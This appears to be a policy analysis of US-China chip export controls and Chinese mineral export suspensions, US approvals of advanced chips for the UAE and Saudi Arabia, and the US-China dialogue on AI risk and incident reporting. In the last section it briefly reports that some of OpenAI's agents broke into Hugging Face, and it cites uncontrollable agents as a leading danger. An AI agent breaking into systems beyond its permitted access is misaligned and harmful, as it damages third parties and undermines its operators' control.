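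Industrial policy, reinforced by fear of an American cut-off, is therefore the most likely explanation, although much of the evidence for it comes from unnamed people. Such a policy can still affect the negotiations. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". The controls' bargaining value depends on whether Beijing wants the chips, and a year of small import quotas gave American negotiators good reason to lower their estimate of it. Beijing has also gained a concession it can later make to Washington or Nvidia, which is to approve imports of the H200s already waiting in Hong Kong. Its own companies would be glad to have them.

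## Chip controls and mineral bans: threats, suspensions and deadlines

### From the minerals ban to the truce

China's mineral exports give it more leverage than its import permits do, because American manufacturers depend on those minerals. In December 2024 it used this leverage against the United States alone for the first time. On 2 December the outgoing Biden administration restricted the sale to China of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry. The next day China's Commerce Ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, infrared optics and ammunition, and tightened its checks on graphite exports. It also banned selling American military users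 any product with both civilian and military uses.

The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. American buyers therefore have almost no other source of new gallium. Some antimony also got around the ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large quantities were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico, although Beijing had forbidden buyers in other countries to pass the minerals on.

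The two governments escalated again in autumn 2025. The United States keeps an Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended it to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October Beijing announced new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. From December, foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Trump replied the next day by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

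Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended the ownership rule for a year. Beijing suspended its October rare-earth controls for a year and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. Neither government repealed its export restrictions. The tariff relief and the rare-earth pause were originally due to end on 10 November 2026 but now run to 10 January 2027. Beijing never suspended the ban on sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. It also kept the licensing system it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths.

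### How an expiring suspension works

A government that stops applying a restriction can either repeal it or suspend it for a fixed term. After a repeal, it needs a new measure to retaliate. Officials must draft the measure, a minister must announce it, and the other side can call it an escalation. After a suspension, the restriction stays in law and takes effect again when the term ends, unless the government renews the suspension. If China's Commerce Ministry had done nothing in November 2026, the minerals ban would have returned on the 28th. *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg analysis published in Hindustan Times, points out that Beijing could have retaliated this way without announcing a new restriction.

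A suspension also lets a government trade the same concession more than once. If Beijing repealed its ban on gallium exports to the United States, it would give American manufacturers all future access at once, and could ask only for what Washington would give that day. If it suspended the ban for, say, two months, it would give them only two months of access and could ask for something more when the suspension ended.

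However, the manufacturers will value those two months at less than 2, because they can't plan a production line around a permit that may lapse. They have reason to stockpile and pay more for supplies from elsewhere, which gradually weakens the threat. Washington is encouraging the move to other suppliers. On 17 November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

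Renewing the suspension of a mineral ban is weak evidence of goodwill. Chinese companies earn money from mineral exports, so Beijing gives up only the chance to apply pressure, and only until the next deadline. Kydd's argument about small gestures implies that a state planning to exploit its rival would also renew. Washington would learn more if Beijing let the suspension lapse, because Beijing would be risking its own tariff relief.

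The length of a suspension also affects how soon a government can retaliate by letting it expire. If the other side breaks the spirit of a truce in the first month of a one-year suspension, the government may have to wait eleven months, whereas under a two-month suspension it never waits more than two. Short terms therefore suit a government that expects trouble and would rather not announce an escalation itself. Beijing's first suspension of the minerals ban lasted about a year, and its second lasts two months.

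### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close a gap in its chip controls. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 text did not expressly address Chinese companies that rented computing time in data centres abroad. Chinese firms that could not buy Nvidia's best chips therefore rented them by the hour, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

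The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies if the computing power goes to companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

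Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that also governs the H200 licences. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. It equals about 330 of the newer B200s, based on Nvidia's published figures. For comparison, Washington had licensed Nvidia to sell 75,000 H200s to ByteDance alone. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share workloads, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work between sites.

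The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs American permission, regardless of what it said when it bought the chips. Exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they must treat a refusal to provide these records as a warning sign.

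A separate requirement covers advanced chips sent to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The text also includes a threat of import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. Washington is therefore bargaining with these five governments as well as Beijing, and is asking the five to police their own data centres.

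Data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that this exemption covers only computing power used exclusively for that purpose. The exemption spares companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. Its limits will be hard to enforce, since the same chip can rank videos or train a language model.

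The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau will decide case by case, so Washington can enforce the rule strictly or hardly at all without amending it. The Bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, though Morrison Foerster considers the Bureau's position on past arrangements contestable. If the Bureau is right, even an operator that stops serving Chinese customers now could face penalties for having served them before.

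The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reports. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they expected to rent, their other sources would have to grow by almost half to replace it. The actual loss should be smaller, because some rentals fall below the threshold, some serve recommender systems, and some operators will receive licences. But Beijing's own import limits have made Chinese developers more dependent on overseas compute by forcing companies such as ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland.

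### From the rule to the minerals extension

The Commerce Department released the rule on a Monday, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump distanced himself from it that day. He told reporters that selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

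Two Chinese ministries responded on Tuesday 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or give a date.

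Beijing matched its language to the strength of the American measure, responding more strongly this time than it had to a milder move in May 2026. *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers read Washington's guidance that month, on chip sales to Chinese companies' overseas units, as a clarification of existing rules. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices" but made no threats, as Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) shows.

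Both ministries said in November that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. The terms Washington published after the 2025 meeting contained no promise to refrain from new chip controls, so Beijing was accusing Washington of breaking an unwritten understanding. Such understandings are easy to dispute because each side can define a breach to suit itself.

Trump landed in Shenzhen on Wednesday, and Xi met him at the airport, a courtesy Chinese leaders had rarely extended in nearly fifty years. They held talks on Thursday 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, sat beside Trump. Their agencies had helped draft the new restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Trump told Xi that the two countries would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge. The governments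 promised an action plan for stable relations, but in their first accounts they gave no start date for the tariff cuts they had already negotiated on $30 billion of each other's goods.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied the company to bring him back. The next day, three days before the deadline, China's Commerce Ministry extended the minerals suspension to 27 January 2027. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped fulfil a pledge from the presidents' summit in May. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huang's return and the two Chinese decisions were connected.

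### Why Washington issued the rule

The rule could have been a deliberate test of the truce. It came just before a summit and eleven days before the minerals deadline, when Beijing could most easily have retaliated. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said it "sends a message to the CCP", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but he did not write the rule. There is more reason to suspect a bargaining motive from Bessent, whose department wrote it. He had led American negotiators in the 2025 trade talks and had described an earlier chip licence as a "negotiating chip".

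But if the administration wanted to use the rule as leverage, it should have told Beijing what would get the rule softened or withdrawn. The public record of the Shenzhen talks contains no such offer. Trump also weakened any threat by defending chip sales on the day the rule came out and by helping to restore the best-known opponent of chip controls a week later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing its own rule is unusually direct evidence of a divided administration. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the drafting. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the statement unprecedented and said it may reflect a breakdown in coordination, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in UA.News' *US restricts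 Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

The quarrel was partly about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer with data centres in Malaysia. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, but the company says it follows all regulations. Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Trump said Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed the decision to avoid a confrontation with China. Horsley (2026), in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, describes a long "tug-of-war" between Lutnick's department, which promotes exports, and officials who favour a harder line. Asked on 16 November about the two secretaries' views, Trump said he could not call either "wrong or right".

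The division explains the odd press release better than it explains the rule itself. Officials probably did not write a 132-page regulation in the four days after Huang resigned, and trade lawyers had been waiting for one since Washington abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal probably does explain the timing, although the Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections and Democrats were accusing Lutnick of letting chips reach China.

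The most likely explanation is that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted the rule for security reasons, and that the scandal let them overcome the Commerce Department's resistance. Trump must at least have tolerated it, since the Council works for him. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that the rule still leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The Commerce Department will therefore do much of the work of applying the rule.

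The rule still worked as a commitment test, although probably nobody designed it as one. American officials learned that Beijing would keep exporting minerals for at least two more months after a major new restriction, and Chinese officials learned that the president would not defend the rule with much conviction. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Trump's support for Huang was "a huge victory" for China, because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports whatever his officials wanted.

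### Why Beijing held back

Beijing had reasons to fear a fight. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so. Xi also faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. But if Beijing was afraid to retaliate, it would have done better to keep quiet, because Washington can now judge it by whether it follows through on the Commerce Ministry's 17 November threat of countermeasures. The ministry limited that risk by keeping the threat vague, so it can still say that the time to act has not come.

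China's restraint looks more like patience than a decision to give up on retaliation. The existing rental business is safe until February, and nobody yet knows how many licences the Bureau will grant. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Given his employer, he has reason to present restraint as a choice. But the length of the minerals suspension's extension is consistent with his account, since a government that had given up on retaliation could have renewed it for another year. The shorter term could also be meant to roughly align the suspension with the rest of the truce.

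Confidence is harder to separate from patience, since a confident government can also take its time. Beijing has reason to be confident. Bloomberg credits China's mineral and rare-earth controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025, and American manufacturers have found no replacement for Chinese gallium since then. Yet the controls did not prevent the November rule. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute apart from the truce and "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. If he is right, Beijing has in effect accepted the November rule and is using the minerals threat to deter the next restriction.

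How much Washington should infer from the extension depends on when Beijing decided on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American officials begin by thinking it 50 per cent likely that Beijing is willing to retaliate over chips. They expect a willing Beijing to let the suspension lapse 60 per cent of the time after such a rule, and an unwilling one 10 per cent of the time. When they see an extension, they should lower their estimate to

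(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

If Beijing had decided on the extension before 16 November and never reconsidered, it would have extended whether or not it would tolerate chip controls, and the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Wilder thinks Beijing probably planned the extension before Huang's return and may have announced it early to send Trump a message, but he does not say whether the plan predated the rule. The extension is therefore only modest evidence that Beijing will tolerate chip controls, and American officials would be rash to treat it as permission for more controls.

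### The deadlines ahead

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Garcia Herrero advised Xi's officials to use the weeks before the summit to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. A new Congress arrives in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. Washington is also investigating Chinese manufacturing overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs. People familiar with the plans say these tariffs would not push overall rates above the levels agreed with China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

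| Date | Decision or deadline |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 in Miami |
| End of 2026 | Washington expects to finish its overcapacity investigation |
| 10 January 2027 | Tariff relief and the rare-earth pause expire |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the data-centre rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | The minerals suspension expires |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres need licences to keep serving Chinese companies |

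Because the minerals suspension outlasts the tariff truce by 17 days, Beijing can see whether Washington renews the tariff relief before deciding whether to keep exporting gallium. But the suspension ends three weeks before the licensing deadline for data centres. Unless the Bureau publishes its decisions early, Beijing will have to renew the suspension or let the ban return without knowing how much rented compute its companies will lose. Another short extension, to a date after 17 February, would let Beijing see the decisions first. If the Bureau then refused most of the licences and Beijing renewed once more, Washington would have good reason to conclude that the threat of 17 November was empty.

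## Chips for the Gulf states, approved in stages

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes no advanced chips and lacks the leverage over American factories that gallium gives China. It has therefore had to make substantial concessions to obtain American compute. It can offer money, energy for data centres, military help and looser ties with China.

### G42 turns away from China

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is the UAE's main AI developer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American officials were worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, which had supplied equipment for its data centres. Within weeks G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023).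 Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) quotes him as saying in February 2024 that G42 had already divested all its investments in China.

That July, however, Bloomberg (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belongs to a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, so Xiao's statement could be true of G42 even though Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled the assets. G42's promise to leave China was part of a secret deal with the Biden administration, so outsiders can't tell whether the transfer broke that promise.

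In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and announced a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (Microsoft, 2024). Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted both governments while drafting it. They agreed to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and customer checks. In June, White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the investment because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

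Washington also let Microsoft bring chips into the UAE for its own data centres. Microsoft puts its total under Biden-era licences at the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s from the newer Blackwell generation. By Nvidia's specifications a GB300 is at least seven times as fast as an A100, so the second licence covered fewer than 10,000 physical chips. That licence was better evidence of American policy than Trump's remark that Nvidia's best chips would stay in the United States. *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (Associated Press, 2025) pointed out that he had made the remark just before Microsoft disclosed the licence in November.

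### From the campus agreement to licence-free chips

Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. On the 15th his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an agreement there to build a five-gigawatt AI campus, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. The UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Commerce Department left these quantities out of its later statements, so they are less certain than the licences that followed.

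G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised it and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its reported annual share. Xiao promised that G42 would keep matching in the United States whatever it built at home. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to develop a further system of safeguards, including cryptographic tracking of chips and checks on who uses them.

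On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the quantity limit on advanced chips for selected buyers. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), exporters no longer need licences to send these chips to Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42, or eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or an approval by name. Squire Patton Boggs therefore objects to press accounts that describe the rule as ending licensing.

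| Date | Recipient in the UAE | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| May 2025 | Whole country | 500,000 chips a year (reported, preliminary) |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| 10 July 2026 | Government agencies and eight American companies | No licence needed |
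| 10 July 2026 | G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires automatically unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by the expiry date, they must apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know what would satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. The idea may have come partly from Abu Dhabi, since Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a mostly American-owned company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

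### What staging does

In a staged release, the supplier announces a large allowance but licenses only a small part of it at first. The supplier then checks how the recipient guards the chips and whether promised investments have arrived, and licenses more if it is satisfied.

The announcement commits the supplier to little, since it can still refuse every licence. The recipient starts risking money as soon as it builds power supplies and data halls for chips that may never arrive. With the first licences, the supplier risks only the chips it has released, while the recipient must open its sites and customer records to scrutiny. During the checks, the supplier may fail to detect cheating, and it may also impose new conditions after the recipient has invested. Later licences benefit both sides more, but they also expose the supplier to larger losses and leave it with less to withhold.

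Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier may release 100,000 chips. For every 10,000 chips released, it gains 1 if the recipient is honest and loses 3 if the recipient diverts them. The supplier thinks the recipient is 80 per cent likely to be honest. Releasing all the chips at once therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

The supplier could instead release 10,000 chips, run a check that catches three-quarters of cheats, and release the other 90,000 a year later if the recipient passes. The first stage is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Only a quarter of cheats remain in the second stage, so it is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 27 = 5.85. If the year's delay reduces the second stage's value by a fifth, the two stages together are worth about 4.9.

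| Situation (invented numbers) | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely honest, check catches 75% of cheats | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 98% likely honest, same check | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 80% likely honest, check catches nobody | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% likely honest, cheats wait for the second stage | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Staging approvals limits the loss from a broken promise. If the recipient is almost certainly honest, though, the delay can do more harm than the protection does good, because the checks are unlikely to catch anyone. In the bottom row, a recipient who is willing to wait before cheating guards all of the first 10,000 chips, then diverts the next 90,000, so good conduct in a small first stage proves little. A supplier can reduce this risk by making the stages more equal and keeping a valuable licence in reserve.

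The Emirati licences followed this pattern only in part. G42 went from a limit of 35,000 chips to no limit in under eight months. In explaining the change, the Bureau cited the UAE's export controls, its investments and its help in the American war against Iran, but not any inspection of the first chips. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times. This military help was strong evidence of the UAE's willingness to fight Iran beside the United States, but weak evidence of how carefully it would keep chips from Chinese users.

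The July rule in effect replaced the cap on how many chips G42 could import with a deadline for importing them. As with China's minerals suspension, the concession will end if the government does nothing. But chips that arrive before April 2027 will stay in the UAE, so G42 has good reason to import as many as it can power before then.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, received the same initial allowance as G42 with fewer visible concessions. It was about six months old and had no history like G42's to undo. If Washington had set the quantity as a reward for leaving China, G42 should have received more. The equal allowances look more like a decision to treat two partners alike, and Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with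 the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. Divestment may still have been a condition for G42 to receive any chips.

The July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE, so Humain still depends on licences. In October, Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts of computing, or about 27,000 chips. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) lists about 6,000 Blackwell chips in late 2026 and 21,000 from the next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027. The total is below the 35,000-chip allowance, but that allowance counts GB300 equivalents and the later chips are considerably faster, so Humain may need further approval.

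Humain also has commercial reasons to expand in stages. It wants three gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and intends to sign up customers before it builds. The cloud company Nebius has preliminarily agreed to take up to 50 megawatts. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain and a Saudi infrastructure fund signed financing deals worth $667 million in November 2026. Slow deliveries to Humain could therefore result from a shortage of customers or money as easily as from American caution.

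### What the Emirati commitments cost

G42's divestment is largely a sunk cost. Once G42 had replaced Huawei as a supplier and given up its Chinese shares, it could not recover the expense by breaking its other promises. The transfer to Lunate weakens the divestment as a signal, because a sale within Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire may have cost him very little. How much the divestment reveals depends on whether the signal came from G42 or from Sheikh Tahnoon, its chairman.

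The UAE could recover part of its investment in the United States. It has pledged $1.4 trillion, and in July 2026 it reaffirmed its promise of matching investments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The unspent part is a promise to pay in instalments, and the UAE can sell the assets it has already bought, perhaps at a profit. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock*, one person said that Emirati funds had discussed investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI. An investor with no intention of guarding chips might want those shares just as much, so buying them does little to distinguish sincere partners from insincere ones. The purchase does put Emirati wealth where Washington could freeze it, which resembles the escrow Patell and Guest describe, although the two governments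 have announced no terms for forfeiting the money.

G42's security undertakings mostly tie its hands. Staff and audits cost money every year, but G42 faces the heavy penalty only if it breaks an undertaking and is caught. The credibility of these promises therefore depends on how likely inspections are to detect a breach.

### Objections and replies

Critics' main fear is that China will get the chips or computing time on them. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites press reports that American intelligence had caught G42 providing technology that helped China improve its missiles. The report is partisan and relies on journalists' accounts of secret intelligence. G42 denied the 2023 allegations about its Chinese ties, and Xiao told Fortune that the company let no sensitive information leak from its data-centre link to the United States. Jacob Helberg, the under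 secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. He added that such concerns arise with most American partners, even Canada.

Washington also depends heavily on what the companies report. The Senate Democrats object that G42's new safeguards let it shape the standards by which others will judge it. Helberg, however, testified in February that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). G42 had announced the system only the day before, and had said only that it intended to build it. The Bureau has export-control staff in the UAE who can inspect buildings and count machines, but they can't easily see what customers compute on them. That would require technical checks on the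 chips themselves.

American commercial interests make Washington's approvals harder to interpret. Microsoft expects to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The July rule also promised favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

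The military and commercial reasons for the July rule are strong enough to explain it without corruption, but they don't rule corruption out. Either way, Emirati officials may have learned from the approvals that investment and military support win chips faster than a clean security record. Staged licensing works badly if recipients draw that conclusion, because they have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

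Finally, Washington's leverage shrinks as the data centres fill, since it can't easily take back chips that are already running. It keeps some influence because the November 2026 data-centre rule also covers installed chips that serve Chinese companies, operators will want newer chips every few years, and American companies will run much of the Emirati capacity. But the United States wants Emirati investment and the use of military bases in the Gulf, so cutting off G42 would hurt American interests too.

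In November 2026 G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements, but it did not say whether it would become an American company. If it applies to keep its status instead, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. Making renewal depend on an inspection of the chips already delivered would restore the check that the July rule left out.

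## US-China talks on AI risk and model testing

Washington can ask to inspect chips in Abu Dhabi because the UAE needs US licences. It has no similar hold over China's AI developers, so any agreement with Beijing on the dangers of AI has to suit both governments. The two governments can cooperate at four levels: talking about the risks, exchanging the practices they use to test models, reporting serious incidents to each other, and testing each other's models. By late November 2026 they had talked, on and off, for two and a half years and had agreed to report incidents, but had not said publicly how.

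### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry. Each government left the other's complaint out of its account, so outsiders could tell what each side had raised but not whether the other had responded. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

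At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in nearly the same words in their written accounts, so neither can claim that the other invented it. But the promise required little sacrifice, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and they set up no way to check compliance. By Kydd's argument about small gestures, a state that meant to cheat would have agreed just as readily.

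### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent also promised a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead in AI.

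Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. In the remarks carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of improving AI governance for the "common welfare of the international community". He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

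Guo presented the dialogue as an outcome of the summit before Washington had issued a parallel statement. By speaking first, Beijing chose how to describe the agreement and made it awkward for Washington to deny. The timing might mean that Beijing wanted the dialogue more than Washington did, but Guo was answering a question at a daily press briefing, which may partly explain it.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

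Bessent met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Stanciuc (2026) wrote the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

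On CNBC that Monday, Bessent said he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. His examples of these dangers were uncontrollable agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks. In July, some of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible.

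Beijing accepted the incident channel within the week. The White House announced it in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The American column below relies on the fact sheet quotations in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

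| Term | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
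| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except the name. Trump told reporters he prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" means fake. Bessent had said on 20 September that the forum would be called the "US-China AI dialogue", so the American name changed within a week. Xi may have agreed to the new term, but his Foreign Ministry did not use it.

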